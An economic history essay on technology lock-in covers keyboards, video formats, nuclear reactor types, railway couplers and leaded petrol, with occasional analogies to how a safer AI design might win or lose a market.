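In most later measurements, Dvorak was a few per cent faster than QWERTY. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of Dvorak training than they had been on QWERTY, although the study had no group that received extra QWERTY training. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. Puffert reports a higher estimate of about 10% from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics.

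If the advantage is 4%, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining needs 2,500 hours of typing to recover the time, or about two and a half years at four hours a day. At 10%, it would take 1,000 hours. The Independent Institute, which published Liebowitz and Margolis's book on the subject, reposted a 1999 article that concludes that because retraining isn't worthwhile, QWERTY is efficient and there is no market failure.

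This conclusion holds for people who already type on QWERTY. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so generations of them might have gained a little if everyone had moved to Dvorak together. But the gain cannot matter much to most people, because computer users can now change their layout with almost no expense or effort beyond retraining, and few do.

In the popular account, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, used it to win a contest in Cincinnati in 1888. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports of many other contests and of a typist who reached 126 words a minute on a rival machine, the Caligraph. They infer that QWERTY won because no competing layout could beat it.

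Puffert replies that David's explanation depended on typing schools and manuals, not on one contest. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but they give no evidence that any did so when touch typing was new. Chance may well have helped to select QWERTY, but QWERTY was probably within 10% of the best known alternative.

### Betamax and VHS compared

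Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched VHS in 1976. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) explains that both designs came from the same earlier Sony machine and cost about the same. They differed mainly in the cassette. Sony wanted one the size of a paperback, while JVC chose a larger one that held more tape.

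The table combines figures from Cusumano and colleagues and from Liebowitz and Margolis. It gives the longest recording time on sale by the end of each year and Betamax's share of the two formats' combined production.

| Year | Betamax recording time | VHS recording time | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 hour | not on sale | 100% |
| 1976 | 1 hour | 2 hours | 61% |
| 1977 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 56% |
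| 1978 | 3 hours | 4 hours | 40% |
| 1979 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 39% |
| 1984 | 5 hours | 8 hours | 20% |

The evidence on picture quality is mixed. Liebowitz and Margolis cite four reviews by a consumer magazine, which preferred VHS in two, preferred Betamax in one and found no difference in the other. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS was no better than Betamax and may have been worse. The comparison also depends on tape speed, because slower tape records for longer but gives a worse picture. JVC's staff objected when Matsushita, its parent company, doubled the recording time to four hours. But Puffert notes Liebowitz's argument that for any given recording time, the larger VHS cassette could run its tape faster and so give a better picture.

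Betamax cassettes were smaller, and Sony was usually first with new features, such as wireless remote control and hi-fi sound, although its rivals often matched them within months. VHS was better for recording a whole film or football game. Someone who recorded short programmes and cared most about the picture may have had reason to regret Betamax's defeat. But most buyers in late 1977 could get four hours on VHS or two on Betamax for about the same price, so they probably had little reason to prefer Betamax.

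VHS took the lead over Betamax in the late 1970s, when three-quarters of American video recorder owners bought no pre-recorded tapes. Film rental boomed in the 1980s. Shops stocked more films in the more popular format, and buyers then chose the format with more films. Arthur suggested that this process decided the contest, but it happened only after VHS was ahead. It helps to explain why Betamax disappeared instead of surviving as a second format.

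Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Betamax had the early lead and still lost, which suggests that a market can switch when something better appears. But by the end of 1977, manufacturers had made only about 170,000 more Betamax machines than VHS machines, less than 0.1% of the 240 million recorders they would make in the two formats by 1988. An AI design that arrived after most buyers had chosen would have to displace a mature standard, which VHS never had to do.

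### How expectations tip a market

Buyers in Arthur's model look only at past sales, but people choosing a video recorder also had to look ahead, because they might want to rent films or exchange tapes for years to come. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, and separately Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, developed the economic theory of such markets in the 1980s. David drew on Katz and Shapiro's work to argue that a system can win merely because buyers expect it to.

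Suppose each buyer values Betamax at 12 and VHS at 10, apart from how many others own each format. Each format then gains up to 8 in value, in proportion to the share of other households that will own it. If a buyer expects VHS to win a share x, Betamax is worth 12 + 8(1 − x) and VHS is worth 10 + 8x, so the buyer chooses VHS if x is more than 0.625. If everyone expects VHS to take the whole market, they all buy it and get 18. If everyone expects Betamax to win, they all buy that and get 20. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even if nobody has bought a recorder yet.

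VHS can win even if every buyer prefers Betamax, because each buyer may not know that the others prefer it too. A format's owner therefore has to persuade people that the format will win, and can do this by recruiting sponsors, announcing products and licensing the design to other manufacturers.

JVC was better than Sony at getting other companies to adopt its format. Sony started preparing its factory before asking other companies to adopt Betamax, and it would not make machines for them to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused. JVC supplied machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help improve the design.

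The American television maker RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem and doubled the recording time of VHS within two months, and RCA agreed to sell Matsushita's machines. Cusumano and colleagues report that General Electric and three other American brands joined the VHS group the same year because they thought RCA's format would probably dominate the US market. By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 machines a month, compared with 65,000 for the Betamax group.

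The developer of a safer AI design could also license it widely and sign up well-known customers early. This might reassure buyers that the product will last and that other companies will support it. But these steps would do less to tip the market than they did for video recorders, because network effects among language models are weak.

### The three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis use the recorders to distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as would happen if the formats were equally good and chance had picked VHS. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, the market did not choose a better alternative that was known and feasible.

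In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) count only the third kind of path dependence as a market failure. They require anyone alleging such a failure to name a specific policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. Neither the keyboard nor the video recorder example meets this standard. Retraining typists would probably have cost more than it gained, and nobody has shown that most buyers would have been better off with Betamax.

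Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because people who know they would gain from a better path will pay to bring it about. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objects that this argument is circular, since it assumes that markets correct their failures in order to show that they have none. What is profitable for one firm, given what everybody else uses, may not be best for everyone. David also asks why sceptics about markets should have to prove that the loss is large when defenders have not proved that it is small. To prove either, one would have to model a world in which another design had won.

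The objection is sound, but the Navy trial still cannot support the claim of a ten-day payback, which was about the size of the loss. David's more modest claim is easier to defend, because it requires only that several stable outcomes were possible and that the events which selected one had little to do with the merits now in dispute.

Puffert accepts the strict standard as useful for policy but thinks it too narrow for judging history. His best example of a bad outcome is the small coal wagon, which British railways used until the middle of the 20th century. One historian estimated that replacing these wagons with larger ones owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have had to compensate them. Most of the savings would have come only after a large share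 of the old wagons had been replaced. The wagons stayed until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. This may be a third-degree case, although the historian did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

### Who bears the loss

Calling a winning design inferior requires saying by what measure and for whom. QWERTY may slow typists by a few per cent, and VHS may have given some viewers a less sharp picture. In both cases the loss falls mainly on users or their employers, who could pay to switch if it mattered enough to them, so Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is somewhat persuasive.

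The argument is much weaker when the loss falls on outsiders. Their definition of the third degree counts the total benefit to society, so harm to outsiders can qualify. But outsiders may not know they are at risk, and each has a reason to let others pay for prevention.

Suppose a safer AI system would cost each of 1,000 firms $10,000 more than the leading one, and would spare a million strangers an expected harm of $20 each. Switching would cost the firms $10 million in total and prevent $20 million of expected harm. The strangers are unlikely to find one another and raise the $10 million. If a government rule could make the firms switch for $2 million in administrative costs, society would gain $8 million. The market outcome would then be a third-degree failure, even if every firm were satisfied with what it had bought.

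This conclusion depends on someone having good evidence, at the time of the choice, that the alternative is safer. A trial would not be enough if the alternative's inventor ran it and used a different measure for the rival.

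## How the light-water reactor shut out its rivals

Nuclear power is a better test than keyboards or video recorders of whether a safer design can lose, because a reactor accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that the inertia behind these reactors "blocked other solutions that were both safer and more economical".

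The main study of the case is *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), in which the economist Cowan applies Arthur's model. Cowan argues that light water won largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines, and that it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market. The evidence for this account is good, but the evidence that the rival designs were safer or cheaper is much weaker.

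### Coolant, moderator and fuel

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons that split more atoms. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split atoms more efficiently. They also need a coolant to carry the heat away. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, by the physicist Richard Jones, explains how the choice of moderator and coolant affects the fuel.

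Ordinary water is cheap and can serve as both the moderator, which slows neutrons, and the coolant, but it absorbs neutrons. A light-water reactor therefore needs a small core and enriched uranium, which contains more of the easily split uranium-235 than the 0.72% found in nature. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive and hard to make. Graphite is also a good moderator, but it is solid, so the reactor needs a separate coolant, such as a gas.

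| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Fuel | If cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | The chain reaction slows, but leftover heat can melt the fuel |
| Heavy-water (Canada's CANDU) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Power rises until the shutdown systems act, and leftover heat remains |
| Gas-cooled (Britain's Magnox and AGR) | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium (Magnox) or lightly enriched uranium (AGR) | The gas cannot boil and the large core heats slowly, but fuel can still melt |
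| High-temperature gas-cooled | Helium | Graphite | Enriched uranium in coated particles | A small reactor can lose its leftover heat without pumps |

The leftover heat comes from radioactive material in the fuel, which continues to decay after the chain reaction stops. At first it is about 6% of full power, or well over 100 megawatts (MW) in a large reactor. A compact core makes this heat harder to manage. The heat melted fuel at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. At Fukushima, the hot metal around the fuel also reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded.

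### A reactor for submarines

Diesel-electric submarines had to surface often to recharge their batteries, while a nuclear submarine could stay underwater for months. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor project, developed two designs. One was the pressurised-water reactor, a light-water type that uses high pressure to keep its water from boiling. The other used liquid sodium as coolant and proved less reliable.

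Light-water reactors suited the Navy well because their small cores were a great advantage in a submarine and the armed forces already had enriched uranium. The Navy's prototype started up on land in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in 1955. By the end of 1960, according to Cowan, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33.

President Eisenhower committed the country to civilian nuclear power in 1953, and adapting a naval reactor was the quickest way to get it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to do more research first but was overruled. It then paid most of the cost of a 60 MW plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The plant could not produce power economically, but it established Westinghouse, which built the Navy's reactors, as a supplier of civilian ones.

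The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, reports that Westinghouse and General Electric (GE) had told Congress they would not sell commercial reactors without such a limit. Even the lowest estimate of the Act's value to the industry up to 2005, about $14 billion, exceeds the $12.7 billion that the AEC is known to have spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The limit applied to every type of reactor, but it gave buyers less reason to pay extra for a safer one, since the largest losses would fall on others.

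### Fixed prices and a rush of orders

In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 650 MW light-water plant at Oyster Creek from GE. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* recounts that the price was $66 million and that GE would bear any extra cost. GE promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the cost the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon offered similar "turnkey" contracts, and both companies lost a lot of money on them.

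Liebowitz and Margolis expect that selling below cost early on will help a better technology catch up. In the reactor market, the two strongest companies used this tactic to extend their lead, and smaller makers could not afford to match their prices.

The AEC had meanwhile been paying for demonstration plants of several types. Progress on the two sides was very uneven:

| Date | Light water in the United States | Rivals in the United States |
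|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Shippingport opens | A sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated experiment starts |
| 1963–64 | GE sells Oyster Creek | The AEC gives up on organic-cooled reactors, then on sodium-graphite ones |
| 1966 | GE and Westinghouse stop offering fixed prices after 13 orders | Fuel melts in the Fermi fast breeder reactor |
| 1967 | Utilities have ordered about 44 more plants, nearly all light-water, without fixed prices | Peach Bottom, a gas-cooled demonstration plant, opens |

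These buyers had almost no operating experience to go on. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 MW, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 MW. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek started up in late 1969.

The end of 1967 is a reasonable date for when the light-water reactor won the American contest, though there was no single deciding moment. By then, a rival would have needed to build a large plant, prove that it worked and persuade utilities to abandon a design that most of them had already chosen. In 2016, GE and Westinghouse reactors still made up about 80% of the country's nuclear capacity.

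In Europe, light-water reactors started out behind gas-cooled ones. By 1965 Britain had built more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined, according to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, and they were gas-cooled. It had also exported one Magnox reactor to Italy and one to Japan. France had its own gas-cooled design and saw Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, partly as a way to spread it to the rest of Europe.

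But American subsidies covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States, which helped GE, Westinghouse and their European subsidiaries. According to Cowan, American orders then convinced Europeans that light water was good, and the Europeans' willingness to give up their own technology convinced American utilities. France dropped its gas-cooled design in 1969 and then built pressurised-water reactors under licence from Westinghouse.

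Gas-cooled reactors had an early lead in civilian plants but lost to light-water reactors, which had a head start in naval research and engineering, a much larger home market, and richer companies behind them.

### Two kinds of learning

Besides learning by doing, people who build reactors find out how good the type is, which helps them decide whether to build more.

Cowan cites the economist Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing the first nuclear plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and that completing the second cut it by another 4%, for a combined saving of about 15.5%. For a rival's first plant to cost no more than light water's third, the rival design would have had to be about 15.5% cheaper before any savings from experience.

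Other factors outweighed this saving. Gillespie and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted construction costs rose by an average of 14% a year for plants begun between 1966 and 1975. Larger reactors were more complicated, safety rules changed during construction, and delays were expensive. Light-water reactors probably did benefit from experience, but utilities ordered them because they expected costs to fall, before they could see whether costs were falling.

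Cowan uses a problem from probability theory to show how learning about merits can favour the leader. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and must decide how long to keep trying each one. Suppose a light-water plant reliably costs 100, while a rival type has an even chance of costing 80 or 130, and the only way to find out is to build one. The rival's expected cost is 105, so a utility that needs one plant should choose light water.

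Someone who needs ten plants should try the rival first. If it costs 80, they build nine more, and if it costs 130, they build nine light-water plants. The expected total is 105 + ½(9 × 80) + ½(9 × 100) = 915, compared with 1,000 for ten light-water plants. Trying the rival therefore saves the industry an expected 85 but costs the first utility an expected 5. Of the 61 American utilities that owned nuclear plants, 31 had only one reactor.

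This is a good reason for a government to pay for the first plants, as the AEC did. But one plant is a poor test of a reactor type. The AEC's sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, differed greatly from the successful experiment before it, and its equipment failures led the AEC to drop the whole type. When a good design is dropped after a few bad results, nobody discovers the mistake. Light water, by contrast, had a naval programme in which engineers could find faults and fix them.

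### Were the rivals safer?

The best-known British critic of light-water reactors was Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist and the government's chief scientific adviser from 1971 to 1974. He feared that a crack in the steel vessel of a pressurised-water reactor could grow until the vessel burst. No power reactor's vessel has failed in this way, but Soft Machines suggests that Three Mile Island and Fukushima partly vindicate the wider British worries about light-water reactors.

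Gas-cooled reactors have had accidents too. In October 1957 fire broke out in one of the Windscale Piles, two reactors in north-west England that made plutonium for bombs. It spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms, and the authorities banned the sale of local milk. The Piles were cooled with air, whereas Britain's power stations used carbon dioxide in a sealed circuit, so the fire is weak evidence of how safe those stations were. More relevant evidence comes from France, where fuel melted at the gas-cooled power station at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and again in 1980.

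Heavy-water reactors have a different weakness. If the coolant in a light-water reactor boils away, the reactor also loses its moderator, and the chain reaction slows. A CANDU, which is a heavy-water reactor, keeps most of its moderator in a separate tank, so the chain reaction continues and the reactor's power rises. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* (2015) explains that every CANDU plant has two independent systems that can stop the reaction within two seconds. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid.

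The commission does not consider the rise in power a safety concern. It adds that if both systems failed, damage to the core would itself stop the reaction. The commission knows these reactors well, but it also licenses them throughout Canada, so any other conclusion would be awkward for it. Lockheed Idaho Technologies, working for the American regulator, modelled a large pipe break with delayed shutdown in a later CANDU design. The company called this scenario extremely unlikely, but thought its potential consequences serious enough to study.

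The worst nuclear accident happened in another type of reactor that light water had shut out of most markets. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl used graphite as its moderator and ordinary water as its coolant. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, and the chain reaction ran out of control. Chernobyl had only one shutdown system and partial containment, so it is a poor guide to CANDU's safety. But it shows that replacing light water with another design would not necessarily have made nuclear power safer.

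Some of the danger of light-water reactors came from how quickly companies made them bigger. Small early reactors gave off too little heat after shutdown to cause much trouble. Reactors of 1,000 MW needed emergency systems that could pump in water for days, and companies sold these reactors before anyone had fully tested the systems. In 1969 the AEC had only three people evaluating emergency cooling designs. Calculations in 1971 suggested that steam might keep the emergency water out of the hottest parts of the core. Tests in 1978 went better than expected, but by then utilities had ordered nearly all of the country's reactors.

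Small high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which came later, have the strongest safety case. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) compared reactor designs using information from the manufacturers. In that comparison, a 134 MW helium-cooled design and two new light-water designs of about 600 MW, from Westinghouse and GE, could all remove their leftover heat without pumps. Light-water reactors, the leading technology, had gained one of the gas-cooled reactor's main safety features. Westinghouse later enlarged its design into the AP1000, which now runs in China and the United States.

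### Were they cheaper?

Early forecasts gave no clear answer. Cowan reports a 1954 survey of American cost studies, with these results in tenths of a cent per kilowatt-hour:

| Reactor type | Projected cost of electricity |
|---|---|
| Boiling-water (a light-water type) | 6.4 |
| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
| Pressurised-water | 6.8 |
| Sodium-graphite | 10.3 |

The survey warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. Thirty years later, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Power Options Viability Study* found several advanced designs potentially viable, but still lacked enough information to determine which would be economically competitive.

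Gillespie and colleagues conclude that, of the reactor types the AEC built, light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in both experiments and demonstration plants. The organic-cooled plant at Piqua, Ohio, did not start until two years after it was completed, and two heavy-water projects had delays and operating problems. This is the best evidence against the claim that the market rejected something better. The evidence is limited because there were few plants and light water had started earlier, but nobody at the time could point to a cheaper American reactor that worked.

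Britain built 26 Magnox reactors between 1956 and 1971. By one reconstruction, their lifetime cost was 8 pence per kilowatt-hour in modern money, 5.3 pence less than electricity from the new pressurised-water station at Hinkley Point C. But Magnox reactors turned heat into electricity about a third less efficiently than American light-water reactors, and most of the stations were finished late and over budget, as Physics World notes.

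Their successor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), began badly. The company that won the contract for the first station, Dungeness B, had not expected its token bid to win, and it went bankrupt four years into the project. The station's first reactor started in 1983, 13 years late, at four times the planned cost. But the last two AGR stations each took eight years, and one, Heysham 2, came within 5% of its original estimate. Cowan adds that AGRs had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

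By then the British government had decided to switch to pressurised-water reactors. The state electricity company supported the change because it expected lower construction costs, and because the world had about 150 of these reactors and only five AGR stations. The second reason was an example of increasing returns, since the world's experience with light water had become a reason to choose it.

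Of light water's rivals, heavy water is the most likely to have been a good alternative. In Cowan's comparison of operating records up to 1987, it performed better than light water. It stays ahead when each country counts equally, though by much less, because light-water plants did extremely well in Belgium and Sweden. These figures do not adjust for differences in regulation, and a reactor that runs more of the time is not necessarily cheaper over its whole life.

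The history therefore doesn't meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, which requires a better alternative that was known and feasible. CANDU might have been one in some countries. Gas-cooled reactors achieved their good results after most buyers had chosen a design, and did so partly because British engineers had been allowed to keep practising.

### Why CANDU survived

Canada had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant, so a reactor that ran on natural uranium spared it from depending on American fuel. A government-owned company developed such a reactor, called CANDU, and Ontario Hydro, a utility owned by the province, bought 20 of them. Canada also exported some, including to South Korea, Romania and China.

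CANDU had a protected niche like the one in the worked example of Arthur's model. Guaranteed buyers kept the design in use and gave its engineers enough work to improve it. But most other countries could buy enriched fuel, so they had less reason to pay for heavy water, and CANDU never threatened light water's lead.

### What the first buyers wanted

The light-water reactor also began in a protected niche. The Navy did not need electricity at a competitive price, so the reactor could develop for years without competing with coal or other cheap power. When a civilian market appeared, the light-water reactor was ready before its rivals and became the incumbent.

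The Navy had chosen the light-water reactor because it was compact, reliable and available soon. These priorities suited a submarine, but a power station on land has room for a larger core. Civilian buyers who adopted the design also got its small core, which is part of the reason light-water reactors overheat so quickly when they lose their coolant.

Gas-cooled reactors had a military origin too. Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, supplied electricity to the public, but its designers had optimised it to make plutonium for weapons. They designed it to be refuelled while running, because plutonium for bombs has to come out early. Removing it early wasted fuel and created more nuclear waste. Neither of Europe's two main contenders began as an attempt to find the safest or cheapest way to generate electricity.

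A niche for an unusual AI design would probably have similar effects. If its first large customer were a hospital system that needed to check every recommendation, developers would get better at making models that people can check. An army that wanted fast decisions from small computers would pay for speed and compactness, and civilians might later end up using a design that nobody had chosen for its safety.

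### Gas-cooled and other advanced reactors by 2026

High-temperature gas-cooled reactors have been slow to return. The first large American one, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, closed in 1989 after spending much of its ten years out of service. In December 2023, China began commercial operation of a 210 MW station at Shidao Bay with two small reactors of this type. Earlier that year, engineers had switched off the power to each reactor's cooling system, and both reactors cooled down without emergency equipment.

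This safety raises costs, because a reactor has to be small to shed its leftover heat in this way. It would take ten of the 134 MW reactors in the National Research Council's comparison to match one 1,350 MW light-water reactor. Making many identical units in a factory might recover some of the extra cost, but only if customers order enough of them.

Regulation has been another obstacle. John Lindberg points out in Nuclear Engineering International that nuclear rules developed alongside light-water reactors, and that detailed American rules make other designs especially hard to license. In December 2023 the US regulator approved construction of a small test reactor designed by Kairos Power and cooled by molten salt. It was the first reactor not cooled by water that the agency had approved for construction in more than 50 years. As of late 2026, no high-temperature gas-cooled power station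 was operating commercially in the United States.

Lindberg recommends starting in niches such as industrial heat, where light-water reactors have less of an advantage. The reactor developer X-energy and the chemical company Dow have planned four 80 MW gas-cooled reactors for a factory in Texas. The factory needs very hot steam as well as electricity, and doesn't need a 1,350 MW reactor.

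## How law brought in safer railway couplers and unleaded petrol

American utilities were free to keep ordering light-water reactors, but American law has forced other industries to give up entrenched technologies. An 1893 law made railways replace the device that joined their wagons, and rules that began in 1973 made oil refiners take the lead out of petrol. In both cases, a safer technology displaced one that nearly everybody used.

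### The link and the pin

In the 1880s, workers joined most American freight wagons with an iron link and a pin, a device Americans called the "man killer". The International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers* describes how a worker stood between two wagons as they came together and guided the link into its slot with one hand. He had to pull that hand away before the buffers met, while dropping the pin into place with the other. In 1893, one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

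These accidents cost the railways little. Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted a known risk or a fellow employee had caused the accident. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of fatal accidents at work led to any compensation, which averaged about half a year's pay. Much of the harm from the railways' choice of coupler, such as trainmen's lost fingers, was therefore an externality.

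In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that worked like two hooked hands and locked when the wagons met. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, the Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger carriages in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight wagons. Passenger carriages rarely left their owner's lines, whereas freight wagons travelled over many companies' lines to avoid being unloaded at each junction.

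### Why no railway gained by changing alone

Hibberd (1903) points out in *Automatic Couplers* that workers could also join the new type of coupler to a link and pin, so it had, in effect, a built-in converter. This kept trains with both kinds of coupler running, but somebody still had to handle the link.

Suppose a railway owned 5% of the country's wagons and fitted all of them with the new coupler. If wagons mixed at random, only one in twenty of the railway's couplings would join two fitted wagons. The railway would pay the full cost of the change and get a twentieth of the safety benefit. Across the country, if a share x of wagons had the new coupler, only x² of couplings would join two fitted wagons.

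Railways also had too many designs to choose from, with more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887. That year the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired wagons, recommended Janney's type after testing several. Its standard specified only the outer shape and main dimensions, and left the locking mechanism to manufacturers. In 1888 the company that made Janney's coupler waived parts of a patent so that competitors could make compatible ones. By 1903 American railways used about eighty versions, all of which could couple with one another.

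The standard settled which coupler to buy, but each railway could still wait for the others to buy it. In 1888 fewer than a tenth of the nearly one million freight wagons had safety couplers. Several states passed their own coupler laws. McChord (1913), a member of the federal railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), judged in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* that these laws had made things worse because they led to different couplers in different states.

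### What the Safety Appliance Act added

Railway lobbyists told Congress that reform would cost $25–30 million, or roughly $25–30 a wagon, and bankrupt the industry. The railway unions supported reform, as did Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed. The ICC's first accident statistics, published in 1889–90, helped their case.

The U.S. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, railways could not haul a wagon in interstate traffic unless it coupled on impact and workers could uncouple it without going between the wagons. Each violation carried a $100 penalty, several times the lobbyists' estimate of the cost per wagon. The Act specified how couplers had to perform but did not name Janney's coupler. It also barred railways from arguing that workers who kept working with illegal wagons had accepted the risk.

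The ICC extended the deadline twice. In December 1897 it gave the railways two more years and, as the Monthly Catalog's *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2* records, required them to report on their equipment every six months. It later added seven months, to 1 August 1900. In *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, Usselman (1984) notes that many railways blamed the mid-1890s depression for their delay in buying the brakes that the same Act required.

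The ICC appointed its first equipment inspector in 1899 and had 31 by 1913. McChord reports that inspectors found defects in 312 of every 1,000 wagons in 1904 and 45 in 1911. Early automatic couplers had faults even when railways maintained them. In one 1897 count, coupler failures caused 2,155 of 5,755 cases of trains coming apart.

### How much of the improvement came from the law

The table combines McChord's figure for equipment fitted by 1893, Hibberd's figures for January 1897 and January 1898, and injury rates calculated from McDonald's data.

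| Year | Wagons with automatic couplers | Couplings between two such wagons, if wagons mixed at random | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 23% | 5% | 49 |
| 1897 | 49% | 24% | 29 |
| 1898 | 61% | 37% | 31 |
| 1901 | nearly all | nearly all | 11 |

The depression probably caused some of the fall before 1897 by reducing traffic. The injury rate then fell by nearly two-thirds between 1898 and 1901, as railways converted the last wagons. This fits the x² rule, although inspections also began in those years.

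Coupling accidents killed 433 railway employees and injured 11,277 in 1893. In 1911 they killed 209 and injured 2,966, although the railways had almost twice as much rolling stock. Railways were not becoming safer in general. Based on the International Labour Office's figures, coupling injuries fell from 12.9 to 2.4 per 1,000 employees between 1893 and 1907, while all other injuries rose from about 23 to 50. Better reporting may explain part of that rise, but it would also have made the fall in coupling injuries look smaller than it was.

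The couplers clearly worked, but it is harder to tell how many the railways would have bought without the law. Aldrich writes that railways began to install them after 1888 because they raised productivity as well as safety. But the share of wagons fitted rose by only about three percentage points a year in the five years before the Act, by six or seven a year over the next four, and by 21 in the 18 months around the first deadline. We would expect some acceleration even without a law, since each converted wagon made the next conversion more useful. The timing suggests that the deadline also mattered, and brought in railways that would otherwise have held out for years.

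The railways gained too. McChord says the new couplers and brakes made longer, heavier trains possible. If so, the safety tax was negative in the long run, which the lobbyists had not expected.

Britain made coupling about as safe as it was in America without adopting automatic couplers. In 1899, Parliament rejected a bill to require them. In 1901, by Aldrich's figures, coupling killed 0.74 per 1,000 British trainmen and 0.78 per 1,000 American ones. A British official gave much of the credit to the shunting pole, which let workers couple goods wagons without going between them, and also cited better lighting and discipline. Continental railways without automatic couplers did worse, with coupling death rates typically as high as North America's or slightly higher. A cheap addition to an old design can sometimes improve safety as much as a new design, but only if people use it consistently.

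### Why refiners put lead in petrol

An engine knocks when part of its fuel ignites too early, which wastes power and can damage the engine. In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead prevents this. Adding a few grams to a gallon of petrol let carmakers build more powerful and efficient engines, and it was the cheapest way for refiners to prevent knock.

Lead was a known poison, and several workers died in 1924 making the lead additive for petrol. But in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and leaded petrol became the standard fuel. Its exhaust exposed everyone to small amounts of lead, and doctors could not trace harm in a particular person to a particular car.

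Refiners could replace lead by processing petrol further to produce more of the molecules that resist knocking, but this required more equipment and energy. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that removing most of the remaining lead would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986. Spread over all the petrol Americans bought, that was a little over half a cent a gallon, when a gallon cost roughly a dollar.

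Even at that price, drivers had little reason to choose unleaded petrol for their health. Someone who switched would breathe almost as much lead as before, because nearly all of it came from other people's cars.

### How catalytic converters created a market for unleaded petrol

The first strong demand for unleaded petrol came from a law about other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Carmakers met the limits with catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to help break down these pollutants. Lead coats the metal and ruins the converter, so cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

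Most new American cars from the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which needed unleaded petrol. Without a further rule, few filling stations would have stocked it before the cars went on sale, and few drivers would have wanted a car whose fuel was hard to find. The EPA therefore required larger stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Unleaded pumps had narrower nozzles, and the new cars' filler openings were too small for leaded nozzles.

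After that, the market for unleaded petrol grew as people replaced their cars. Enforcement was weakest at the pump, where leaded petrol was cheaper. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, often after owners had widened the filler opening.

### The phase-down and its lead credits

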